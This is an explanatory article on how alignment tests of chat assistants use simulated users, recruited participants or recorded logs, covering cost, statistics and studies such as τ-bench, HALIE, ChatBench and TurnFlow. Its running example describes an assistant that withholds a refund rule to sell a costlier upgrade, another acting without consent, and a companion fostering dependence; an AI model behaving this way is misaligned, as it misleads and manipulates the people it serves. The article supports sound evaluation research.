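# Simulated humans in interactive alignment tests of language models, compared with real participants and static datasets

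## What is an interactive alignment test, and who can play the human?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold conversations and, increasingly, to act for people by booking, buying or editing things. Alignment research studies whether such systems do what the people they work for want, and whether they treat those people honestly. In an interactive alignment test, a person or a stand-in for one talks with the assistant, and each of their messages depends on what the assistant has just written. Researchers then score how well the assistant served or respected that person.

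Most tests of language models contain no conversation of this kind. In a typical benchmark, the model answers each prompt on a fixed list once, and a program or a reader marks the answers. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, collected 1,015 records of people using four language models for tasks that ranged from crosswords to summarising text. Models that scored better without interaction did not always produce better results when people used them. On some measures, the model with the worst non-interactive score did as well as the others or better once people worked with it.

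In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) class a study as static if its participants only look at single replies, so including people does not by itself make a test interactive. They allow an automated test to count as interactive if its simulated users capture how a conversation develops over several turns and if the researchers check the results against real users. The candidates for the human role are therefore a recruited person, a recorded conversation, and a program that simulates a person.

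### The loop

The human side starts with a goal that the experimenter knows but the assistant does not, and with some way of choosing its next message. The assistant under test reads each message, may call tools (for example, to look up a booking or issue a refund), and replies. The two sides alternate until a stopping rule ends the conversation, for instance when the human side says goodbye or after twenty turns. The transcript, the real-world outcome, or both are then scored.

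In symbols, let $g$ be the hidden goal, $h$ the human side's way of replying and $A$ the assistant. At turn $t$ the human side sends $u_t$ and the assistant answers with $a_t$:

$$u_t \sim h(\cdot \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim A(\cdot \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$$

The goal $g$ appears in the first expression and not in the second, so the assistant can learn about it only from what the human side writes. The whole exchange, tool calls included, is the transcript $x$, and $R(x, g)$ is its score. What researchers want to know is the expected score

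$$V(A, H) = \mathbb{E}_{(g,h) \sim H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim (A, h, g)}\,[R(x, g)]$$

where $H$ is the population of people who will use the assistant. In words: draw a person from the population, let that person talk to the assistant, score the result, and average over many people and many conversations.

$A$ covers more than the model. Lee and colleagues stress that people interact with a system that includes a model, a screen, and software that assembles the prompt and controls how the answer appears. Changing any of these can affect the conversation and therefore the score.

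*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, is a widely used version of the loop with a program in the human role. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction hidden from the assistant and without seeing the assistant's tool calls. When the customer model writes an agreed stop signal, a program compares the company's database with the one correct final state and checks that the assistant's messages contain the facts the customer needed. The score, $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

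Nobody observes $V(A, H)$ directly. A study with recruited people estimates it for those who sign up for studies, who may differ from the assistant's eventual users. A test with simulated humans estimates $V(A, S)$, where $S$ is a population of programs. Its error has two parts:

$$\hat{V}_n(A, S) - V(A, H) = \big[\hat{V}_n(A, S) - V(A, S)\big] + \big[V(A, S) - V(A, H)\big]$$

The first bracket is sampling noise, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ independent conversations. The second is the sim-to-real gap, which running more simulations does not reduce. A recorded conversation supports a narrower estimate of how good the assistant's next message is in a situation that another assistant helped to create.

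### A traveller with a budget and a false belief

Yesterday evening, a hypothetical traveller paid $210 for a basic economy ticket from New York to Seattle. The flight leaves on a Thursday three weeks away, but she would now rather fly on the Friday. She is willing to pay up to $60 extra but has not mentioned it. She believes airlines never refund basic economy tickets.

Her airline follows the rules that Yao and colleagues wrote for their air-travel tasks. Staff cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket. Any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or can pay to move to a higher cabin and then have staff change the flight. Suppose Friday's basic economy seat costs 245 dollars. Cancelling and rebooking would then cost her 35 dollars more, while upgrading and then switching days would cost, say, 120 dollars more. She can afford only the first option, but she rules it out because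 of her false belief.

The belief also matters outside the example. For flights booked at least a week before departure, airlines must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel within 24 hours without penalty, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* (2013). If a caller wants to change a flight and mentions booking it yesterday, the department expects the airline's agent to disclose the rule and offer to cancel and rebook, unless the airline waives its change fee. The department considers it unfair and deceptive not to tell such customers about the rule.

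The traveller asks to move her flight to Friday. The assistant looks up the booking, sees the fare type and the time of purchase, and correctly replies that it cannot change a basic economy flight. She writes back that she feared as much, and that cancelling wouldn't help because she would lose the $210.

A good assistant corrects her, explains the refund, asks what she is willing to spend, quotes the 35 dollars, and cancels and rebooks once she agrees. A worse one offers the upgrade for 120 dollars without correcting her. She declines, thanks it, and keeps a flight she did not want, although everything the assistant said was true.

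A reasonable scoring rule would give 1 only if she ends up with a Friday seat within her budget, knows she could have had her money back, and agreed to the cancellation before it happened. Consent needs a separate check. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could get full marks on their tasks after acting without the customer's confirmation, because the final database is the same with or without it.

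**With a recruited person**, the experimenter hands the participant a card listing the booking, the wish to fly on Friday and the 60-dollar limit. The false belief is harder to arrange. The experimenter can ask participants to pretend, or use a short quiz beforehand to find people who really hold it. If they really hold it, a question after the conversation shows whether the assistant changed their minds.

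**With a recorded conversation**, the researcher takes a log of a similar traveller talking to an older assistant, cuts it after the remark about losing the money, and asks the assistant under test for the next message. A reader marks whether that message corrects the mistake. Every assistant responds to the same words, so the results are easy to compare. But if the new assistant asks about the traveller's budget, it gets no answer, because the next line in the log replies to what the older assistant wrote.

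**With a simulated human**, the researcher puts the contents of the card and the false belief into a language model's instructions and tells the model to reveal the budget only when asked, though simulator designs vary a good deal. The model can answer any question and can play the same traveller a thousand times with different budgets. But it may not portray the false belief realistically. Its training data probably covered the 24-hour rule, so it may drop the belief at the first hint, or it may cling to the belief because the instructions include it, whereas a real customer would do neither.

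### Producing turns, giving feedback, judging

The human side of these tests involves up to three jobs, which different parties can do. One is to write the turns that keep the conversation going. Another is to give feedback as the person the assistant is serving, through a rating, a complaint or a refusal. The third is to judge the finished conversation against a standard.

| Job | Recruited person | Recorded conversation | Simulated human |
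|---|---|---|---|
| Producing turns | Replies to whatever the assistant writes | Supplies turns up to the cut and none after it | Replies to whatever the assistant writes |
| Giving feedback | Reports their own experience | Holds only reactions to an earlier assistant | Generates a rating or reaction, if its makers built it to |
| Judging the result | Knows what they wanted, but perhaps not what they missed | Cannot judge a new reply; an outside judge must | Can score the transcript, though researchers often use a separate model or a fixed rule |

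In τ-bench, a language model writes the customer's turns, and a fixed rule determines the score without any feedback from the customer. A model that writes turns well may not judge or give feedback well. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) points out that models fine-tuned to write user messages don't produce ratings. The paper therefore examines feedback separately on 4,000 held-out conversations, partly by checking whether a simulator criticises the assistant at about the same points as the real users did.

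Feedback and judgement can also disagree about the same conversation. The traveller who turned down the upgrade may give the assistant top marks because it was polite and, as far as she knows, could have done nothing more. A judge who can see her budget, the fare rules and the time of booking would give it zero. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the user's first-person perspective and an observer's third-party perspective. They combine this with two other distinctions, between the process and the final output and between quality and personal preference, to get eight kinds of measurement. Standard non-interactive tests use only one of the eight, a third party's view of the quality of the output. Tests for deception need a third party's view because a user whom the assistant has successfully misled will not report it.

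### Alignment and ability

An alignment test examines how an assistant uses its abilities when the person's interests depend on what it does. τ-bench uses a simulated customer but mainly tests ability. The assistant has to collect information, apply a policy and call the right tools. Yao and colleagues trace assistants' failures on it to difficulty reasoning over databases, following unfamiliar rules and handling requests with several parts.

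In the flight example, either source can produce the same bad outcome. The assistant may not have worked out that the booking was less than 24 hours old, or it may have known and sold the upgrade anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded sales. To separate these, a researcher can open another session with the same booking on file and ask the assistant directly whether the customer could still cancel for a refund. If it answers correctly there but says nothing to the traveller, ignorance is a poor explanation. Because the traveller doesn't state her budget, the researcher can also check whether the assistant tries to find out what she wants before it acts. Theorists formalise this problem as an assistance game.

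Some alignment questions are more about the person than the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues note that manipulative language in a reply doesn't prove that the reply changed anyone's decision. To show that, a researcher has to measure something in people, such as their beliefs before and after the conversation. A test with a simulated traveller can show that the assistant left the false belief uncorrected, but it can't by itself show how many real travellers would have paid the 120 dollars.

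### From telephone booking systems to language models

Simulated users are older than chat assistants. In the 1990s, engineers building telephone systems for booking travel wanted software that could learn a good dialogue strategy by trial and error, which takes far more calls than anyone could collect from volunteers. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed generating the caller's side from a simple probability, $P(a_u \mid a_s)$, the chance of each user action given the system's last action. Such a caller has no goal and no memory. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a simulated customer who names New York as the departure city and, one question later, as the destination. Scheffler and Young then gave the simulated caller a fixed goal, and Pietquin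 made its replies depend on that goal and on a record of what it had already said. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young tested three of these designs on 697 real travel-booking dialogues and found that simple statistics were still enough to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Even so, a simulator could be useful for training. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave theirs a goal and a stack of things still to say, with corrections added to the top whenever the system misunderstood. They trained a tourist-information system on its dialogues and then tested the system with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 tasks.

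Most of those simulators exchanged coded actions, such as "inform: area = central", which their designers had to list in advance. Language models removed that restriction, and one can now play a customer who can discuss anything, given a paragraph of plain-text instructions. Yao and colleagues used such a simulated customer in 2024 to compare assistants, where earlier work had relied on fixed dialogues, rule-based callers or crowdsourced volunteers. *HumanLM* (2026) argues that existing simulators mostly copy the surface of how users write and miss the underlying beliefs and emotions, and it trains a model to generate those states before writing a reply. General progress in language models has not made simulators reliably realistic either. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 were not much better at imitating particular users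 than a base model with 8 billion parameters.

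## Why is it hard to run these tests with real people?

People vary a great deal, even when they have the same card and the same assistant. One traveller may get her Friday seat while another gives up after the first refusal. A researcher comparing two assistants therefore needs enough conversations to tell the difference between the assistants from the differences between the people.

### How many conversations, and at what price

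Suppose one assistant succeeds in 60% of conversations and another in 65%. The researcher wants 80% power, meaning that four out of five studies of this size would detect the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. If every conversation comes from a different person, the number per assistant is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.24 + 0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

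where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences are expensive to detect. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 350 conversations per assistant, and telling 60% from 62.5% takes nearly 6,000. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would raise the 1,470 to about 2,490.

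Lee and colleagues paid crowd workers 3 dollars for a ten-minute chat, or 18 dollars an hour. At that rate, the 2,940 conversations needed to compare two assistants would take 490 hours of participants' time and cost 8,820 dollars. Half-hour tasks, for which they paid 10 dollars, would bring the total to 1,470 hours and 29,400 dollars. Specialists cost more. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced programmers 150 dollars an hour in one study, so 490 hours of their time would cost 73,500 dollars. These sums exclude platform fees, staff, and the conversations researchers have to discard.

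An obvious saving is to ask each participant for several conversations. But someone who writes clearly and asks follow-up questions will tend to succeed every time, and someone who gives up easily will tend to fail every time, so a person's second conversation partly repeats the information in the first. If $k$ people hold $m$ conversations each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same person, the conversations are worth only

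$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

conversations from different people. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, five conversations from one person count for about 2.8. The researcher would need roughly 2,650 conversations per assistant from 530 people, instead of 1,470 from 1,470 people. Longer sessions also run into a ceiling: however much they talk, 100 people can never be worth more than $100/0.2 = 500$ independent conversations. Scenarios work the same way. A thousand travellers who all want to move the same flight provide good evidence about that flight and little about customer service.

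### HALIE, a large study and its costs

Lee and colleagues used their Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE) framework to compare three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 on five tasks.

| Task | What participants did | Workers | Pay and time | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | Chatted about an assigned situation | 189 | 3 dollars, 10 min | Whether each reply made sense and was specific; willingness to chat again |
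| Question answering | Took a quiz, with a model's help on half the questions | 342 | 5 dollars, 15 min | Accuracy, time, number of queries |
| Crosswords | Solved a puzzle with a model as teammate | 350 | 10 dollars, 30 min | Correct letters and clues, perceived helpfulness, enjoyment |
| Summarisation | Corrected ten summaries written by a model | 39 | 10 dollars, 30 min | Amount of editing, outside readers' ratings |
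| Metaphors | Wrote sentences with a model's suggestions | 32 | 4 dollars, 10 min | Time and queries per sentence, satisfaction |

The crossword results show why testing with real people can be worth the money. Participants rated one GPT-3 version the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their letter accuracy on only one, and on another puzzle the people who used it did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that participants mistook its fluent, confident errors for help.

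They also discuss difficulties with cost, reproducibility and subjectivity. To reduce cost, they suggest that language models could simulate some human behaviour, but they insist that researchers run the evaluation with real users at least once to establish the true results and find out which automatic measures track them. They complain that many papers are hard to reproduce because they leave out basics such as the number of users and the instructions, and they published these details for their own study. Ratings are subjective because people interpret instructions and rating scales differently. Having each person try all four models would have removed some of that variation, but it would have lengthened a summarisation session from 10 summaries in half an hour to 40 in two hours. They also had to exclude some models because people would have waited too long for replies. One of these was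 about 50 times slower than a GPT-3 version they kept.

### The models change before the results are out

Ethics review, the experiment and its interpretation can take weeks to months, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and mid-2025 language models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The trial measured what novices can do with models rather than alignment, but any long human study has a similar timetable.

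Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants access to both, so the result averages over a changing set of models. Keeping the set fixed would have given a clearer result about older systems. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session.

The answer was also very uncertain. On the main outcome, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a model that cuts success by three quarters and one that multiplies it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than that. Participants attended 37 sessions on average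 and put in roughly 22,600 hours in total, and nine of them completed all three tasks. By the formula above, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

Repeating a human study is harder than repeating an automated one. OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 models that Lee and colleagues tested, and *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that AI companies often update systems without announcing it. A second team must also find new participants, who may have had another year of practice with chat assistants. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run randomised trials of this sort, and the difficulties they described included shifting user habits. If the two results differ, the cause could be the participants, the model or chance.

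### Goals that are either known or real

To score a conversation, the researcher has to know the hidden goal $g$, and one way to ensure this is to assign it. In HALIE's social dialogues, participants received a situation, such as having lost their keys that morning, and had to talk as though it had happened to them. This protected their privacy and made the conversations easier to compare, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it was less natural than letting people choose their own topics.

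Participants with an assigned goal have little at stake. Someone who plays the traveller may accept the 120-dollar upgrade because the money isn't hers, or refuse it only because the card she was given sets a 60-dollar limit. The researcher could let her keep whatever she doesn't spend, but then she might choose the cheapest outcome over the Friday seat. Lee and colleagues warn that crowd workers' incentives differ from those of actual users, so the study's findings may not apply to actual users.

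If participants bring their own problems, the stakes are real but the researcher no longer knows $g$. Asking them beforehand only partly helps, because a traveller may ask for the cheapest option and then hear the choices and realise she cares more about which day she travels. If the researcher asks afterwards, the assistant may already have changed her answer. A low score could then mean either that the assistant misunderstood her or that the researcher wrote down the wrong goal. For tests of whether an assistant learns what someone wants, this is a more serious problem than cost, because a larger sample doesn't fix it.

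### Participants with their own AI

Real participants may also refuse to join a study or hold back some of their tasks, as METR found. Its study of early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer to finish tasks. In August 2025 it began a follow-up with 57 programmers, who submitted tasks that METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. It estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks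 with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing.

Participants who agree to go without AI may still use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, warns that search engines now show AI-generated text and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

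Most alignment tests compare two assistants, so they don't need a group that goes without AI, but studies of whether an assistant changes people's beliefs or decisions usually do. In any study, online participants can paste the assistant's messages into another chatbot and send back its answers, in which case the researcher pays human rates for responses from a simulated user that nobody designed or checked.

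### Who signs up

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists reliance on samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries as one threat to how well a trial's results generalise. Recruitment rules narrow the sample further. Lee and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Such workers follow instructions well, but they are not typical users of a customer-service assistant. Hong and colleagues needed people in the Boston area who were free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, and 81% of those enrolled were undergraduates.

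In *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*, the recruitment company Prolific claims more than 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries, but a study with special requirements soon uses up a pool. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a search for people with some relevant training, but not experts, to test chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and vetting left 527 usable "red teams".

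Recruiting more people from the same pool does not make the sample representative if the assistant's eventual users are older, less fluent in English or less used to computers than the people in that pool. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* reviews 21 human studies of AI risks, few of which targeted a particular population or otherwise justified their sampling.

### Harms that researchers may not cause

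Researchers can ask people to lose a pretend 120 dollars, but they cannot let an assistant talk a participant out of taking her medicine to see whether it succeeds. Although they do run persuasion experiments on people, with consent and on topics where changing someone's mind does limited harm, they mostly cannot test the outcomes that matter most to safety. Consent is also a problem because a participant who knows that the assistant may mislead her will be on her guard. If the researcher hides the purpose until afterwards, she has agreed to something she did not fully understand.

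Participants can also see offensive output during a harmless task. Lee and colleagues had filtered upsetting situations out of the dialogues and blocked some offensive words, yet one version of GPT-3 answered with a racial slur when a crossword player asked for the name for a young pigeon. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* recommends training participants, debriefing them and, in the hardest cases, using records of past conversations instead. It also mentions simulated people as an option, with ethical problems of their own.

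### What only people can supply, and how to need fewer of them

Only real participants can show how often people regret a purchase, stop trusting an assistant, or notice and reject a false statement. They also adapt in ways researchers may not foresee. In HALIE's quizzes, participants gradually stopped phrasing their prompts as questions and began including the answer choices, and some with the weaker models found that an unfinished sentence worked better than a question. Researchers need records of such behavior to check any claim that a simulator acts like a person.

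Better design removes part of the expense. Paskov and colleagues describe shared task libraries and version-tracking test software, which save each team from building its own. Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their main outcome and methods before they collect data, makes a small study more credible but not more precise. In the laboratory trial, participants with near-full attendance did significantly better on one individual task if they had language models ($P = 0.025$). Hong and colleagues could not present this result as the answer to their main question because they had already named completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome.

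Within-subject comparisons, in which each person uses both assistants, reduce the required sample size more. Comparing 60% with 65% takes about 1,170 people instead of 2,940 if each person's two results correlate at 0.2, and about 730 if they correlate at 0.5. The researcher has to vary the order, because people tire and learn, and has to choose the assistants in advance, so testing a model released next month requires another study. The method also suits some questions badly. Once the first assistant has told the traveller about the 24-hour rule, she no longer holds the false belief that the second assistant was supposed to correct. The researcher then needs a second scenario with a different false belief, and the less the two scenarios resemble each other, the weaker the correlation and the more participants the study needs.

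## What can a fixed dataset not show about an interaction?

A researcher who can't pay for thousands of new conversations may already have thousands in chat logs. The logs contain real people's words about their own problems, and using them takes no recruitment. But every message after a person's first was a reply to an assistant other than the one being tested.

### When the next line no longer fits

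Suppose the airline kept a log of the flight conversation that went badly with its older assistant. In three messages, the traveller asked for a Friday flight, said she would lose the $210 if she cancelled, and politely refused the $120 upgrade.

A researcher now sends the traveller's three recorded messages to a new assistant, which notices when she booked. It answers the first message by explaining that she can still cancel for a full refund, and offers her a Friday seat for $35 more. The next recorded message is the one about losing the $210, so the traveller seems to reject the explanation without giving a reason. The assistant explains the refund again, and she turns down an upgrade that nobody has offered her. The conversation ends without a Friday seat and scores 0, although the new assistant did everything right. If it had copied the older assistant's replies, all her messages would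 have made sense. The mismatch distorts the test most when the new assistant behaves very differently from the old one, including when it behaves better.

In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied a dataset of recorded conversations in which one person asks about a passage they cannot see and another answers from it. When they replaced the recorded answers with those of the best model they tested, 23% of the questions in 100 conversations became invalid. Of these, 44% used a word such as "it" for something that wasn't in the model's answers, and 39% didn't follow from those answers. The other 17% still made sense but now had a different correct answer, so a program that compares replies with the recorded answer would mark a correct reply wrong.

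A test can avoid the misfit by leaving the older assistant's replies in place and scoring only the new assistant's next message. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, does this because even a slight difference in an early reply can invalidate later recorded lines and the rules for scoring them. Every message then fits, but the assistant under test has to continue from replies it might never have given. Li and colleagues compared this kind of test with 1,446 live conversations between people and four question-answering models. GraphFlow scored higher than BERT in the static test (64.9 against 63.2), but people found BERT's answers correct more often (82.6% against 81.0%). This is modest evidence that the ranking changes, because the differences are small and GraphFlow also did better in the live conversations on questions that the passage could answer.

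*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result with newer models. It tested assistants on scenarios in which a user adds or changes requirements over several turns. When one assistant passed a scenario in live conversation and another failed it, the researchers replayed the user messages from one assistant's conversation to the other. Assistants that had failed live passed 45.8% of the time with messages from a successful conversation, and those that had passed live failed 54.2% of the time with messages from a failed one. When an assistant was given the other's whole earlier conversation and wrote only the final reply, these rates rose to 62.5% and 60.4%. Replaying an assistant's own earlier conversation changed the result in at most 3.6% of cases, so chance explains little of these reversals.

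The problem was not visible in the average scores. On 200 matched cases, assistants passed 36.5% of the time in live conversations, 35.0% with replayed messages and 32.5% when they wrote only the final reply. A simulator wrote the user messages, and Chen and colleagues chose pairs of assistants that had disagreed, so an ordinary comparison would contain fewer reversals.

### Reweighting old conversations

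Statistics offers a standard repair for data from the wrong source: count an old conversation more heavily if the new assistant would have been likely to produce it, and less heavily if not. Let $B$ be the older assistant and $A$ the new one. The probability of a transcript is a product of the probabilities of each message. The person's part of that product is the same with either assistant, because it depends only on their goal and on what they have read, so it cancels when one transcript probability is divided by the other. The results of tool calls cancel for the same reason. What remains is a ratio for each of the assistant's $T$ replies:

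$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{A(a_t \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)}{B(a_t \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)}, \qquad V(A, H) = \mathbb{E}_{(g,h) \sim H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim (B, h, g)}\,[\,w(x)\,R(x, g)\,]$$

In theory, then, the weighted average score of the old conversations equals the score that the new assistant would get, provided the old assistant had some chance of writing everything the new one might write. The trouble is the product. Suppose that at each turn the new assistant would only write half of the replies the older one might have written, and is twice as likely to write each of them. The ratio is 2 for half of the recorded replies and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1, as it should be, but the average of its square, called the second moment, is 2. Over ten turns the second moments multiply, and they determine how many unweighted conversations the data are worth:

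$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 2^{10} = 1{,}024, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}024} \approx 10$$

Each recorded conversation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of consisting entirely of replies that the new assistant would give. About ten of the 10,000 do, and each of these gets a weight of 1,024, while the rest get a weight of zero. If the conversations had five turns, about 310 would be usable. If they had twenty, the researcher would need more than ten million logs to get ten usable conversations.

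Real assistants usually differ by much more than a factor of two per reply, because a reply has many words and each contributes its own ratio. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's answers to competition mathematics problems with the same model's answers after one round of feedback. Even in this comparison, the ratios for whole answers were too extreme for reweighting to be feasible.

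A researcher may not notice the failure from the data. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the reweighted estimate shrinks towards zero as interactions get longer, even though it is correct on average over all possible samples. Most samples contain none of the rare conversations with large weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the variance of the weights is about 73,000 after 32 steps and 5.8 billion after 64, but an estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes put the 64-step variance below the 32-step variance.

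Researchers can cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. They can also narrow the question. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reweights real logs one turn at a time, considers only which tool and style the assistant chose, and makes no claim about the value of a whole conversation. Researchers can instead train a model on the logs to predict how a conversation will turn out. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) did this in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* for systems that help users complete tasks, and the predictions correlated strongly with people's judgements in a live trial. But such predictions have to generalise from similar conversations. If the older assistant never told anyone about the 24-hour refund, the logs contain no traveller's reaction to hearing about it, and neither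 reweighting nor prediction can recover that reaction from them.

### The same questions, with and without a person

A fixed test might still be useful if its scores predicted how well people do with an assistant. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) checked this on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The questions covered elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. For each question, the researchers collected answers from a model alone, a person alone, and a person chatting with a model. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

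The main study recruited 650 people in the United States, who earned $5 for about 25 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, sending it at least one message per question as required. Some participants, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before chatting, while the others went straight to the chatbot. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies, but the analysis uses only the main study.

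Chang and colleagues tested each model alone 50 times per question. In one version, the model had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require. These scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points across the five subjects and two models. In a more realistic version, the model received the question and options and could answer freely, which reduced the average difference to 10 points. The table compares these free-text scores with those of participants who used the chatbot from the start.

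| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b alone | Person with Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

On average, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models worked alone. The gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. Someone choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone might well decide differently after seeing the results with people.

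The fixed test was also poor at predicting which questions people would get wrong when using a model. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was 0.45 for those who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for the others. Each question had a limited number of human answers, which lowers any correlation, so Chang and colleagues simulated answers in which people's accuracy followed the model's and found correlations between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the real correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on the group.

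To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern the benchmark assumes, in which the person asks a near-exact version of the question, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. The researchers then looked at conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these, so in most cases people were not ignoring good advice. In 69% of them, the person's opening request was not a near-exact version of the question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out a number the problem needed.

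People using a model also correctly answered some questions that it almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model reached the right answer, apparently because of how the person asked. In others, the person rejected a wrong answer. Participants rejected wrong answers more often with Llama-3.1-8b, which made more mistakes, and this helps explain why the gap between the models shrank. Among participants who first answered without a chatbot, using one corrected 54% of their wrong answers but made 10% of their right answers wrong.

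Chang and colleagues probably enlarged the differences by disabling copying of the question text, so participants had to retype or rephrase it. They argue that people with a question of their own have nothing to copy, and that the free-text test already shows roughly what would happen if someone pasted the question in. This is reasonable for people who think up their own question, but less so for a student with a problem sheet. The study also measures accuracy rather than alignment. It matters for alignment mainly because real requests leave out information the assistant needs, which a complete benchmark question cannot reproduce. The researchers later used the conversations to train a simulated user.

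### Harms that build up over many exchanges

The flight conversation goes wrong within a few messages, but Ibrahim and colleagues are concerned with slower harms. They describe a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test because it is harmless on its own, but together the replies gradually change how the student makes decisions and make the student emotionally dependent on the companion. A test that scores replies one at a time would miss this harm.

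They suggest that a slight bias may have little effect in one hiring decision but influence a recruiter who encounters it in every one, and that empathy that seems harmless in one conversation can lead to an unhealthy attachment after many. Some behaviour also appears only after a few turns. In work they cite, models sometimes began to express humanlike desires only later in a conversation.

They argue for a different kind of test but do not measure how common these harms are. Results from Chen and colleagues support one part of the argument, that assistants can go wrong gradually. In one scenario, a beginner asks for help with a spreadsheet to track inventory, then keeps adding requests, such as barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting. Finally, the user asks for a timetable to build it all in a couple of months. Assistants often noticed the growing workload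 but still wrote the timetable. When the researchers put all the requirements into a single prompt, the assistants handled many of the scenarios they had consistently failed, so a single-turn test would have missed those failures.

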